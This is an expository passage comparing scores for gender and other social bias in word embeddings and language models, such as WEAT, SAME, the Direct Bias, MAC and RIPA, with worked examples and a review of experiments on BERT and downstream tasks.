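Sorting the same words into different sets can change the effect size, even though their vectors stay the same. If "engineer" and "secretary" form X, and "programmer" and "librarian" form Y, both words in X have a score of 0.3 and both words in Y have a score of 0. The effect size is now 2 instead of 0.

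If every target in a set is neutral, all the word scores are zero, so the gap and the standard deviation are both zero and the effect size is 0/0, which is undefined. Schröder and colleagues call this highly problematic, because a trustworthy score should be 0 for a neutral set. They apply the same objection to every set whose word scores are all equal, which goes too far. If every job has a word score of 0.3, the set is skewed towards men, and by their own definition a trustworthy score must not be 0.

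For the same reason, having the software return 0 whenever the standard deviation is zero would not fix the problem. Neutral sets would get the right value, but a set in which every job leans equally towards men would also get 0.

Real embeddings hardly ever produce scores of exactly zero, but scores close to zero also cause a problem. If a debiasing method works almost perfectly and leaves each word in X with a score of 0.0001 and each word in Y with −0.0001, the effect size is 2. If these tiny scores were distributed differently among the words, it could be anything from −2 to 2. The better the method works, the more the effect size depends on differences too small to matter.

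According to the *bias metrics* documentation page for AllenNLP, a library of language-processing tools, WEAT values closer to 0 indicate less biased associations. That is true only for the association being tested, and even then only relative to the variation between words. The page also gives typical values as around −1 to 1, although Caliskan and colleagues found values of 1.41 and 1.81 in GloVe.

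WEAT's defenders can fairly reply that a test of one stereotype should ignore the others. If the question is whether a model ties one list of jobs to men more than another list, then 0 is the right effect size when both lists have word scores of 0.3 and 0. In their 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues prove that the effect size detects a stereotype if every word score in X is higher than every word score in Y, because the mean in X is then higher than the mean in Y and Δ is positive. But a low effect size is not evidence that the job titles are neutral in general.

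Sorting the targets by the model's own word scores, with the higher half in X and the lower half in Y, would guarantee a match, but it would also give almost any embedding a high effect size. If the word scores follow a bell curve, the means of the two halves are each about 0.8 standard deviations from the overall mean, in opposite directions. The effect size is then about 1.6, even if the scores are pure noise. The groups would also differ from model to model. In their later experiments, Schröder and colleagues avoided both problems by sorting jobs by the gender distribution in their test data, which is independent of the model.

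### DistilBERT and GPT

Schröder and colleagues also looked for these problems in real models. They calculated word scores for stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and in OpenAI's first GPT model. The scores for male and female jobs were clearly different in DistilBERT but largely overlapped in GPT.

Schröder and colleagues then compared two selections of job titles for DistilBERT. The word scores of the male and female jobs were almost separable in the larger selection and more distinct in the smaller one. The researchers regarded the smaller selection as the more obvious case of bias, but it had the lower effect size.

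This can happen because complete separation requires only that the lowest score in X be above the highest score in Y. The scores within a group can still be spread widely, and in the formula that spread lowers the effect size. A further calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that for n targets in two equal groups, the effect size of completely separated groups can be as low as 2/√(n − 1). The worst case has one extreme target and all the others close together.

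| Targets in each group | Lowest effect size with complete separation | Highest effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 2 |

With 25 jobs in each group, a model that separates the male and female jobs perfectly may have an effect size of 0.29, while a model whose groups overlap slightly may have one close to 2.

The experiment is good evidence that effect size and separation can diverge in a real model. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between models, because its two effect sizes come from the same model with different words, and different numbers of words. Someone ranking models would normally keep the words fixed. Separation also differs from the amount of bias. Like the effect size, it stays the same when every word score shrinks tenfold, and Schröder and colleagues' own definition of bias does not include it.

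WEAT did better in the comparison between the two models. Effect sizes were high for DistilBERT, where the groups were separate or nearly so, and low for GPT, where they overlapped. Schröder and colleagues accept that large differences in effect size can still reveal real differences in bias. They consider WEAT useful for confirming biases but not for measuring their size.

### The BERT example of 2021

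Schröder and colleagues begin the 2021 draft's case against WEAT with a more striking example. They calculated word scores in BERT for six occupations, three stereotypically male and three stereotypically female. With "footballer" and "bishop" in X and "hairdresser" and "sociologist" in Y, the effect size was 1.7299. They then replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse". They report that the effect size fell to 0.000016, although the new words had more extreme scores and should have raised it or at least kept it high. Replacing only "sociologist" gave −0.0865.

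These figures and the description of the words cannot both be right. With two targets in each group, an effect size of 1.73 requires both scores in X to be higher than both scores in Y, because any overlap limits it to 1.41. "Lawmaker" leans further towards men than "bishop", and "nurse" leans further towards women than "sociologist", so the new pairs must also be completely separated. As the table shows, two completely separated pairs cannot have an effect size below 1.15.

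The example still fails under the other convention for the standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of targets. The draft may well have used that convention, since its figure of 1.7299 is just under √3, the maximum for four targets. The lowest possible value for separated pairs is then 1.00, which is far from zero.

An effect size of zero would require the footballer and the lawmaker to have the same average word score as the hairdresser and the nurse. Variance within the groups, the draft's explanation for the drop, could alone have lowered the effect size only from 1.73 to about 1. A mistake in the code or the group labels seems the most likely explanation.

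At first, the example seems to be persuasive evidence that the effect size can fall to zero as a stereotype gets stronger, even when the words are in the right groups. The conference paper uses the DistilBERT experiment instead, and its theorems do not depend on the BERT figures. Part of the claim is valid, since the invented scores above show that a stronger stereotype can have a lower effect size, 1.66 instead of 2.

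### What a high effect size is evidence of

An effect size can differ from zero only if the groups' mean word scores differ, which requires at least one biased target. In this narrow sense, the 2021 draft's claim that high effect sizes are a certain indicator of bias is correct. But nearly every set of real words has some bias by Schröder and colleagues' definition, so it is more useful to ask whether a high effect size shows that the *stereotype under test* exists.

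WEAT may not meet the requirements when it uses few words. Four target words with different scores can be split into two groups of two in six ways, and in two of these, one group gets the two highest scores. The effect size is therefore at least 1.15 or at most −1.15 in at least a third of cases, even if the sorting has nothing to do with gender. Because a high effect size on its own is weak evidence here, Schröder and colleagues advise researchers always to report the p-value with it.

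With longer lists, the two together are good evidence. If sixteen jobs fall into two completely separated groups of eight, exactly as the stereotype predicts, the p-value is 1/12,870, and it would be hard to maintain that the model's vectors have nothing to do with gender. The proofs above don't weaken that conclusion, which is the one WEAT was built to support. The conclusion does assume that the word lists are a fair choice, and permuting the chosen targets doesn't show how the result would change with other words.

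The p-value does not help to measure the size of a bias, though. Multiplying every word score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the p-value unchanged because the reshuffled test statistics stay in the same order. In the example with "engineer" at 0.50, the p-value is 1/12,870 both before and after the debiasing, while the effect size rises from 0.67 to 2. Within that model, the word scores show that most of the bias has gone, but the p-value and effect size do not.

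Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect size comparable but removes information about the overall strength of the associations. Dividing Δ by the mean attribute difference instead would keep the range at −2 to 2, and a tenfold drop in every word score would then lower the result tenfold. The result would still be zero if both groups had scores of 0.3 and 0, because opposing or matching biases can cancel when one average is subtracted from another, whatever the divisor. SAME also divides by the mean attribute difference, but it does so for each target separately and then averages the absolute values. With two groups, it therefore runs from 0 to 1 in every model and is 0 only when every target is neutral, so it meets both requirements.

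## Do the Direct Bias, MAC and other rival scores do better?

None of the rival scores is both magnitude-comparable and trustworthy. The Direct Bias is magnitude-comparable because it runs from 0 to 1 in every model, but it can give a neutral word the highest score and a strongly biased word a score of zero. MAC, generalised WEAT and relative norm distance have ranges that depend on the attribute vectors, and RIPA has no maximum. None of these four is trustworthy either. Schröder and colleagues proved the conclusions about the Direct Bias and MAC, but their papers contain no proofs for the other three scores, so those conclusions rest on the calculations below.

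### The Direct Bias

The Direct Bias is a year older than WEAT. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, defined it as the average, over all targets t in a set, of

|cos(t, g)|^c

where g is a bias direction for gender and c controls how strict the measurement is. With c = 1, the score is the average absolute cosine. With c = 0, a word counts as 0 if it is exactly at right angles to g and as 1 otherwise. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested this strict setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference for one gender would be unacceptable. But measured cosines are hardly ever exactly zero, so practically every model would score 1.

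The choice of c can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two job titles have cosines of 0.5 and 0 with g in one model, and 0.3 and 0.3 in another. With c = 1, the first model scores 0.25 and the second 0.30. With c = 2, the first scores 0.125 and the second 0.09.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a Direct Bias score of 0.08 for 327 occupations in word2vec, with c = 1, and took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so the occupations' score is above chance but less than twice the chance level.

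They also compared how word2vec and GloVe order occupations along the line from "she" to "he", and found a rank correlation of 0.81. Because a rank correlation compares order rather than the size of a score, it needs no common scale and avoids the problem of differing ranges.

### How principal component analysis finds g

The simplest choice for g is the difference between the vectors of "she" and "he". But a single pair can mislead because words have several meanings. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and people can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John".

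Principal component analysis combines the ten pairs into a single direction, g, by finding the direction along which their difference vectors vary most. This direction, called the first principal component, is the one of length 1 whose squared dot products with the difference vectors have the largest sum. In word2vec, it explained far more of the variation than any other component, so one direction was a reasonable summary of the ten pairs.

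Because of the squaring, a pair whose words are three times as far apart has nine times the weight. Standard software also subtracts the average of the vectors before it finds the component. If the input is the ten differences, this step removes what the pairs have in common, which is what g should represent. Bolukbasi and colleagues' formal procedure avoids this problem by entering both words of each pair, measured from their midpoint, so the average is already zero.

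### A neutral word can score 1 and a biased word 0

Schröder and colleagues' proof that the Direct Bias is magnitude-comparable shows only that the score lies between 0 and 1, since it is an average of absolute cosines. Strictly, the proof should also show that some targets reach 0 and 1 in every model, because WEAT's word score always lies between −2 and 2 but has a different maximum in each model. This is easy to show, since targets that point along g score 1 and targets at right angles to it score 0.

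Their proof that the score is not trustworthy uses a two-dimensional counterexample. In a version with simple numbers and invented labels, "he" is (−1, 2), "she" is (1, −2), "man" is (−1, −2) and "woman" is (1, 2).

The difference between "he" and "she" is (−2, 4), and the difference between "man" and "woman" is (−2, −4). The squared differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8 horizontally and 16 + 16 = 32 vertically, so principal component analysis gives the vertical direction, g = (0, 1). But the vertical differences cancel when averaged, so the average male and female vectors differ only horizontally.

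| Target | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Word score | Direct Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.89 | −0.89 | −0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.89 | 0 |

The target (0, 1) is equally associated with both groups, so it is neutral by Schröder and colleagues' definition, yet it gets the highest possible Direct Bias. The target (1, 0) has the most extreme word score possible in this model, but its Direct Bias is zero.

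The Direct Bias can fairly be defended against the first of these results. The target (0, 1) is much closer to "he" than to "she", and much closer to "woman" than to "man". It counts as neutral only because these two differences cancel in the averages, so it could be called strongly but inconsistently gendered. This defence doesn't work for the score of (1, 0), because that target is closer to the female word in both pairs.

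The counterexample still works when "he" and "she" don't point in opposite directions, as is the case in real embeddings. If all four attribute words get a third coordinate of 5, the cosine between "he" and "she" becomes 0.67, but the differences between the words stay the same, and so does g. The two targets, whose third coordinate is 0, still score 1 and 0.

The fault comes from how the Direct Bias finds its bias direction, g. With a single pair of words, both scaled to length 1, g is parallel to the difference between the group averages, and the score (for any c above 0) is zero exactly when every target is neutral. With several pairs, one can get the same result by using that difference as the bias direction, as SAME does.

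Schröder and colleagues expect principal component analysis to mislead when the words within each group differ more from one another than the groups do. They add that this criticism does not affect Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method. That method also adjusts each gendered pair so that every neutralised word is equally close to both words in the pair.

### Two word pairs that dominated g in BERT

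To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Schröder and colleagues calculated the directions of 25 gender pairs in bert-base-uncased, a standard version of BERT. Most of the directions correlated very weakly with one another. The first principal component mostly reflected two pairs that differed a lot from the other 23. When they left those two out, the new component represented the remaining pairs better.

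A researcher who adds or drops two pairs out of 25 can therefore measure something quite different, even with the same model and job titles. The experiment compares directions, so it does not show how much the Direct Bias of the job titles would change.

If the two pairs dominated because their words were unusually far apart, scaling every difference to length 1 would reduce their influence. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this when they plotted how much variance each component explained. The low correlations among the other pairs are harder to fix, because no single direction can represent pairs that point in many directions. The difference between the group averages gives neutral words a score of zero, as the definition requires, but it too may summarise the individual pairs badly.

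Schröder and colleagues recommend checking the correlations before trusting g. If the correlations are weak, they suggest using several principal components instead of one, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method allows.

### MAC measures closeness to all groups at once

WEAT compares two groups, but many biases involve more, such as stereotypes about Christians, Jews and Muslims. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, proposed a score for such cases. They called it mean average cosine similarity, or MAC, although it actually uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. For one target,

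MAC(t) = 1 − average of s(t, Aᵢ) over all groups i

and the set score is the average over all targets. Manzini and colleagues used religious words such as "church" and "mosque" as targets and stereotype words such as "violent" as attributes, the reverse of the job-title example. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so this makes no difference to the argument.

"Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police" treated a MAC score closer to 1 as less biased, and used MAC to test two debiasing methods on word2vec embeddings trained on Reddit posts. Hard debiasing completely removes the bias directions from neutral words, and soft debiasing partially removes them.

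| Bias | Before debiasing | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

To find MAC's range, take the average vector of each group, with every word scaled to length 1, and let m be the average of these group averages. Then

MAC(t) = 1 − cos(t, m) · ‖m‖

The cosine can be anything from −1 to 1, so the score ranges from 1 − ‖m‖ to 1 + ‖m‖. The score for a set of targets has the same range, because all the targets can lie at the same extreme. This range depends on the attribute vectors through m, so MAC is not magnitude-comparable.

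With one word per group, ‖m‖ is the cosine of half the angle between the two words. MAC ranges from 0.13 to 1.87 if "he" and "she" are 60° apart, and from 0.50 to 1.50 if they are 120° apart. WEAT's word score instead has a wider range when the two words are further apart, because it depends on the difference between the groups, while MAC depends on their average.

Averaging also makes MAC untrustworthy. The four job titles in the first example lean different ways, but each one's cosines with "he" and "she" average 0.30, so all four have a MAC score of 0.70. A neutral word with both cosines at 0.30 would get the same score, but a word with cosines of 0.30 and −0.30 would score 1, MAC's value for no bias.

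Choosing another value for "no bias" would not help. Neutral words score 0.70 when both their cosines are 0.30 and 0.90 when both are 0.10, so no single value fits them all.

Manzini and colleagues started from the reasonable idea that "violent" should not be close to the words for any religion, but MAC cannot distinguish a word that moves away from every religion equally from one that moves away from only one of them. Hard debiasing lowered the average cosine in the gender test from 0.377 to 0.300, which is compatible with a smaller, equal or larger gap between men and women. All six changes in the table are statistically significant, but the test only checks whether the average distances changed. MAC therefore does not support Manzini and colleagues' conclusion that their method decreases bias. They also checked each word's neighbours and found that words with similar biases still clustered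 together after debiasing.

Schröder and colleagues argue strongly against using MAC at all, since it can indicate bias simply because all the vectors in an embedding lie close together.

Schröder and colleagues needed two attempts to settle whether MAC is magnitude-comparable. In their 2021 draft, they tried to prove that it is whenever there are fewer attribute words than dimensions. They correctly noted that some target is then at right angles to all the attribute words, but wrongly claimed that MAC reaches one of its extreme values for this target. All the target's cosines are zero, so its score is 1, the midpoint of the range. The argument shows only that a score of 1 is possible in every model.

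In a revised draft from 2022, Schröder and colleagues reversed the verdict and derived the range much as above. They dropped the "1 −" from the formula and so give the limits as −‖m‖ and ‖m‖, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

### RIPA and the length of word vectors

All the scores so far use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a word's vector. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argued that this is a mistake for embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe. They proposed the relational inner product association, or RIPA, as a replacement for WEAT. For a target t, it is the dot product

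RIPA(t) = t · b

where b is a bias direction of length 1, the first principal component of the differences between paired words. The sign shows which group the target leans towards. RIPA differs from the Direct Bias for a single word, with c = 1, only in keeping the sign and the target's length.

The case for the dot product is that word2vec's skip-gram method and GloVe fit their vectors so that dot products reproduce statistics about how often words occur together. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased if these statistics are the same for it with "he" as with "she". Under idealised conditions, including that the embedding reproduces the statistics without error, an unbiased word has the same dot product with both pronouns.

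Two words can have the same dot product with a target word but different cosines. Suppose the target's vector has length 2 and a dot product of 3 with both "he" and "she", whose vectors have lengths 5 and 4. The cosines are then 3/10 = 0.30 and 3/8 = 0.375, so WEAT's word score is −0.075 and the target leans towards women. The length of a word's vector depends on how often the word occurs in the training text, so WEAT can show a gender bias only because one pronoun is more common than the other.

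Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this often goes unnoticed in gender tests, because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent. They expect more trouble with lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words, whose members have no natural counterparts.

Their other objection to WEAT is that a researcher can get almost any result by choosing the attribute words. "Door" leans more towards men than "curtain" does when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more towards women when they are "man" and "woman". Both times the effect size has an absolute value of 2, the maximum, because each target group contains only one word. For "dog" and "cat", a difference of just 0.001 in the word scores gave an effect size of 2.

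The change of direction is a good reason to be wary of short attribute lists. Ethayarajh and colleagues also call these results highly significant, with p-values of 0, but those p-values are 0 only because the count leaves out ties. With ties included, a test with two targets can never give a p-value below 0.5.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' strongest argument for keeping vector length is a theorem about debiasing by removing certain directions from every word vector. These are all the directions spanned by the differences between the words in each of a chosen set of pairs. They prove that, under the same idealised conditions, removing them is equivalent to training on a text in which no word is biased with respect to those pairs. The proof depends on the original lengths, because vectors scaled to length 1 may no longer reproduce the statistics of the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues had scaled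 every vector to length 1 before debiasing.

Because of this link to the training text, RIPA can show whether an embedding adds to the text's bias. Cosine scores have no comparable reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, on average, skip-gram does not make most words more gendered than they are in the text, but it does for stereotyped words such as "nurse" and words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen".

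Besides the objections to the inner product described earlier, Schröder and colleagues replied that this definition of bias concerns how often words occur together, not what happens when someone uses the embedding. They also noted that Ethayarajh and colleagues consider only the bias of single words.

The two sides disagree about what "neutral" means, and each meaning suits a different use. Equal dot products are the better criterion for studying what word2vec learned from its text, while equal cosines are better for a search tool that ranks documents by cosine similarity. The argument from word statistics applies only to embeddings like word2vec and GloVe, so it gives no reason to prefer dot products in BERT or GPT-2.

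Whatever the merits of vector length, it prevents RIPA from being magnitude-comparable. Since b has length 1,

RIPA(t) = ‖t‖ · cos(t, b)

RIPA has no maximum, because its score is proportional to the length of the target vector. If no vector may be longer than some limit L, the score ranges from −L to L for any attribute vectors, but L would have to be the same in every model for the scores to be comparable. Scaling all target vectors to length 1 achieves that, but it removes the length information that RIPA was meant to keep and turns the score into a signed version of Direct Bias.

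Because RIPA has no maximum, two embeddings could fit the same text equally well and still give scores that differ by a factor of two. Word2vec learns one set of vectors for words and another for their contexts, and only the products of the two have to match the text. Doubling every word vector and halving every context vector leaves these products unchanged but doubles every RIPA score. A fairer comparison would convert each score back into the difference in word statistics it represents. With a single pair of words, this means multiplying the score by the distance between the two words' vectors and by the ratio of context vectors to word vectors.

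RIPA isn't trustworthy by Schröder and colleagues' definition either. In the example with pronouns of lengths 5 and 4, the target's RIPA score is zero although its cosines with the two pronouns differ. With several pairs, RIPA also has the problem with principal components. In the two-dimensional counterexample, the neutral target (0, 1) has a RIPA score of 1 or −1, depending on which way b points, and the biased target (1, 0) has a score of 0.

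### Generalised WEAT

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, extended WEAT's test statistic to any number of groups. They represent groups by first names and pair each group with a list of words. Let âᵢ be the average name vector of group i, m the average of these group averages, and ŵᵢ the average vector of the words paired with group i, with all vectors scaled to length 1 beforehand. For two or more groups, the score simplifies to

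sum over all groups of (âᵢ − m) · ŵᵢ

The score is high when each list of words lies in the direction that distinguishes its group from the others. Since ŵᵢ has length at most 1, the sum is largest when every list points along âᵢ − m. The maximum is the sum of the lengths ‖âᵢ − m‖, and the minimum is its negative. Both depend on the name vectors, so the score is not magnitude-comparable. With two groups, the maximum is the mean attribute difference, the same as for WEAT's word score. In 2021 Schröder and colleagues stated that WEAT's flaws extend to this version, and the calculation confirms this for comparability.

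With two groups, the score is half the difference between the two lists' mean word scores. It is zero when every word is neutral, which is an improvement on the effect size, which is undefined in that case. But like the effect size, it is also zero when the lists contain biased words but have the same mean, so it is not trustworthy.

Swinger and colleagues' algorithm sorts names into groups and searches each embedding for the words most closely tied to each group, so two embeddings usually get different word lists. They did not design the score for ranking models. To test significance, they randomly rotate the word vectors relative to the name vectors 10,000 times and count how often a group's score is at least as high as it was before rotation. Rotation does not change the lengths ‖âᵢ − m‖, so the test evaluates each embedding on its own scale. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased word2vec,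 they found far fewer significant associations for the most gender-divided groups of names. This is evidence that some associations became harder to detect, but it doesn't measure how much they weakened.

### Relative norm distance

Nikhil Garg and colleagues introduced relative norm distance in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018). It compares straight-line distances instead of angles. If v₁ and v₂ are the average vectors of two groups, a target's score is

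‖t − v₁‖ − ‖t − v₂‖

and the set score is the sum over all targets. A negative score means that the target is closer to the first group.

A target's distances to the averages v₁ and v₂ can differ by at most ‖v₁ − v₂‖. They differ by exactly this much when the target lies on the line through v₁ and v₂, beyond one of them, and such a target exists even if all word vectors must have length 1. The relative norm distance for one target therefore ranges from −‖v₁ − v₂‖ to ‖v₁ − v₂‖. When the averages come from vectors of length 1, WEAT's word score has the same range, so relative norm distance is not magnitude-comparable either.

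When summed over a set of targets, the score also fails on trustworthiness, because opposite biases cancel. Even for a single target, it can indicate bias where there is none. Suppose a target of length 1 has an association of 0.30 with both groups, but the group averages v₁ and v₂ have lengths 0.9 and 0.7, because the words in the first list are more alike. The squared distance from the target to each average is 1 − 2 × 0.30 plus the average's squared length. The distances are then 1.10 and 0.94, so the score, which is their difference, is 0.16 instead of 0.

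Garg and colleagues used the score to compare stereotypes across embeddings trained on texts from different decades. If the average male and female vectors moved closer together from one decade to the next, the score's range would shrink, and the scores of job titles could fall even if each title kept the same angle to the bias direction. Reporting ‖v₁ − v₂‖ for every decade would show how much of a trend could have come from the changing range.

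## Do scores that meet the requirements track known bias better?

SAME, which Schröder and colleagues designed to meet both requirements, tracked known bias somewhat better than WEAT in their own experiments. They trained gender biases of known size into 330 copies of BERT and checked which scores detected them. These experiments do not show that SAME did better because it meets the requirements. The test put WEAT at a disadvantage, and the score that did best is not trustworthy. Studies of downstream bias (bias in what a system does on a task) suggest that the choice of words can matter more than the choice of formula.

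### Training a known bias into BERT

Nobody knows exactly how biased an ordinary language model is, so a score usually can't be checked against a correct answer. Schröder and colleagues created one for their 2021 draft, and their 2022 draft reports the same results. They took 258 gender-neutral occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues' word list and assigned each a probability of appearing with a male pronoun. They put every occupation into 30 sentences, such as "the nurse enjoyed his lunch", and picked "his" or "her" at random according to that probability. With a probability of 0.6, "nurse" would get a male pronoun in about 18 of its 30 sentences.

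BERT learns by guessing hidden words. In this extra round of training (fine-tuning), the researchers hid only the pronouns, so a model could improve only by learning how often each job appears with each gender. Every model started as bert-base-uncased and went through the training sentences five times.

The probabilities for each model came from a bell curve. The curve's centre controls the skew (the jobs' average lean), and its standard deviation controls the stereotype (how much the jobs differ). Eleven centres from 0.25 to 0.75 and six standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.35 give 66 combinations. Each combination has five models, each with freshly drawn sentences, for a total of 330 models.

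The researchers then checked that the models had learned the bias. They had each model fill in the pronouns in 20 new sentences per job, and compared its average probability of a male pronoun with the job's actual ratio in the training sentences. They used a model only if the square of the correlation between the two (R²) was above 0.7, which means that a straight-line relationship with one accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the other.

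### Scores for single jobs

This table combines the results of three tests. Higher is better in the first, and lower is better in the other two. For WEAT, the first two tests use the word score and the third uses the effect size.

| Score | Average R² with the training ratios | Variation between models trained on the same ratios | Average change when half the jobs are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
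| WEAT | about 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.0397 |
| SAME | about 0.4 | 0.121 | 0.0016 |
| Direct Bias | about 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.0018 |
| MAC | about 0 | – | 0.0010 |
| Model's own pronoun predictions | above 0.7 (by selection) | 0.096 | – |

WEAT and SAME must get the same R² in the first test, because SAME's word score is WEAT's word score divided by the mean attribute difference, which is a single number for each model. Dividing all 258 scores by the same number doesn't change R², so the first test cannot measure any benefit from magnitude comparability.

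It does seem to show that both scores are much better than the Direct Bias, but part of that gap comes from the test. The Direct Bias has no sign, so it can't tell which gender a job leans towards. Schröder and colleagues therefore compared it with how far a job's ratio is from 0.5. This is a harder test. Suppose that word scores and ratios both follow bell curves centred on neutral, with an R² of 0.4. If we drop the signs of both, the R² falls to about 0.13. SAME's word score would then do hardly better than the Direct Bias. (Dropping the signs costs less in models where most jobs lean the same way.)

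The researchers have separate evidence that the way the Direct Bias finds its bias direction hurts its performance. For models in which SAME had an R² of at least 0.6, they measured the angle between the first principal component, which the Direct Bias uses, and the average direction that SAME uses. The mean angle was 10.9 degrees where the Direct Bias did nearly as well as SAME, and 17.6 degrees where it did much worse.

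This fits the theory, but 17.6 degrees is not a large angle. An error of that size would halve the R² only if the jobs varied about three times as much along the part of the principal component perpendicular to the average direction as along the average direction itself. That is possible, since job titles differ in many ways besides gender, but the experiment doesn't show it.

Even the best word scores, with an R² of 0.4, left 60% of the variation in the training ratios unexplained, although the models had learned these ratios well enough to reproduce them in new sentences. The R² also varied widely, so the word scores worked well in some models and badly in others. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models may represent the bias in a non-linear way, which affects their predictions but not their cosines. If so, even a trustworthy score could miss the bias, because trustworthiness only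 guarantees that a score detects differences in cosine similarity.

### Models trained on the same ratios

The second test comes closest to testing magnitude comparability. Five models trained on the same ratios should have about the same amount of bias, so a good score should give them similar results. Schröder and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the word scores in each model and then the percentage difference within each group of five.

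On average, the difference was 15.0% for WEAT and 12.1% for SAME. The models' own pronoun predictions differed by 9.6%, so some of the variation probably reflects real differences between the models, whose training sentences were not identical. If we take 9.6% as the minimum, WEAT exceeds it by 5.4 percentage points and SAME by 2.5, so dividing by the mean attribute difference removed about half of the excess. This is the best evidence in the study that SAME's scale helps, but the drafts give no margin of error for these averages.

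The Direct Bias is also magnitude-comparable, but its variation of 30.6% is twice that of WEAT's word score, which is not magnitude-comparable. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the Direct Bias's principal component changes more from model to model than the average direction does, which would limit the benefit of a fixed scale.

This test also measures only consistency. A score that gave every model the same number would be perfectly consistent but useless.

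More importantly, all 330 models started from the same version of BERT, so the mean attribute difference probably varied less among them than it does between, say, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Someone choosing between those two models needs to know whether equal biases get equal scores in both. One could test this by training the same ratios into several different models and comparing the scores, but Schröder and colleagues used only BERT. Their result could understate SAME's advantage, because the ranges it corrects for may differ more between separate models. It could also overstate the advantage, because separate models differ in many ways that dividing by one number does not correct.

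### Scores for the whole set of jobs

To test the set scores, Schröder and colleagues treated each model as one data point and compared its score with its pronoun predictions. They summarised the predictions by their mean, their standard deviation across jobs, and their total distance from 0.5, which they call the absolute bias. They tested SAME, which averages the absolute word scores, and two variants. The skew variant averages the signed word scores, and the stereotype variant takes their standard deviation.

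SAME had a higher R² than WEAT with both the standard deviation and the absolute bias, while MAC and the Direct Bias did badly. The stereotype variant did better than SAME on both measures and much better than the scores from earlier papers. It tracked the absolute bias best even though it meets only one of the two requirements. It is magnitude-comparable but not trustworthy, because a standard deviation misses skew.

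The skew variant was the only score with a significant relationship to the mean prediction, and its R² was just 0.21. A model may not predict "he" and "she" equally often for a job that is equally close to the male and female words, which could explain both results. The model could learn to prefer "he" for every job through the layer that turns vectors into word predictions, without moving the job titles towards the male words. This shift would distort SAME and the skew variant but would not affect a standard deviation.

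WEAT's result is hard to interpret because the researchers grouped the jobs by real-world stereotypes but had drawn the training ratios at random. The groups came from stereotype ratings included with the occupation list. In the training data, "nurse" was as likely to get a mostly male ratio as "engineer", so WEAT was testing for a stereotype that the training had not put into the models.

The effect size may even have fallen as the trained bias rose. Any gap between the two groups would come mainly from stereotypes that BERT already had. A wider bell curve adds variance within each group without adding to that gap, which lowers the effect size. R² cannot show whether this happened, because squaring a correlation removes its sign. A fairer test would have sorted the jobs by their training ratios.

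### Leaving out half the jobs

Researchers often have only a short list of targets, so a score should not depend too much on which ones they pick. Schröder and colleagues chose a random half of the jobs 100 times for each model, measured how far each score moved from its value for the full list, and divided that change by the width of the score's range. The average result was 0.0397 for WEAT's effect size and 0.0016 for SAME, so WEAT looks about 25 times less stable.

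Dividing by the full range favours scores that use only a small part of it. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and two random vectors in that many dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. SAME is an average of absolute cosines, so its values may have been near the bottom of its 0-to-1 scale. If they varied between 0.03 and 0.07 across the models, for example, a change of 0.0016 would be 4% of the range in use, the same percentage as WEAT's change is of its full range. Dividing by how much each score varied across the 330 models would have been more informative.

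MAC was the most stable score, at 0.0010, but it had no correlation with the bias of individual jobs, so its stability does not make it a useful measure of that bias.

### Does WEAT predict downstream bias?

Filling in pronouns is close to what BERT does in training, but most people who use a language model care more about downstream bias, such as whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) challenge embedding scores most directly in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They counted 34 papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, and knew of no research confirming that a lower embedding score means less bias in applications.

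They trained English and Spanish embeddings with two methods, word2vec and fastText, which also learns from parts of words. They then made the embeddings more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors after training. They used these embeddings to build systems for hate speech detection and coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. They then measured how the systems' precision or recall differed between groups.

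WEAT's effect size had no relationship with downstream bias that held across tasks, languages and embedding methods. For coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the training text. The same drop in WEAT could therefore go with less downstream bias under one debiasing method and more under the other, which is a serious problem for anyone comparing such methods.

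Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. They still consider it a good tool for describing biases in human texts.

### The word lists have to match the task

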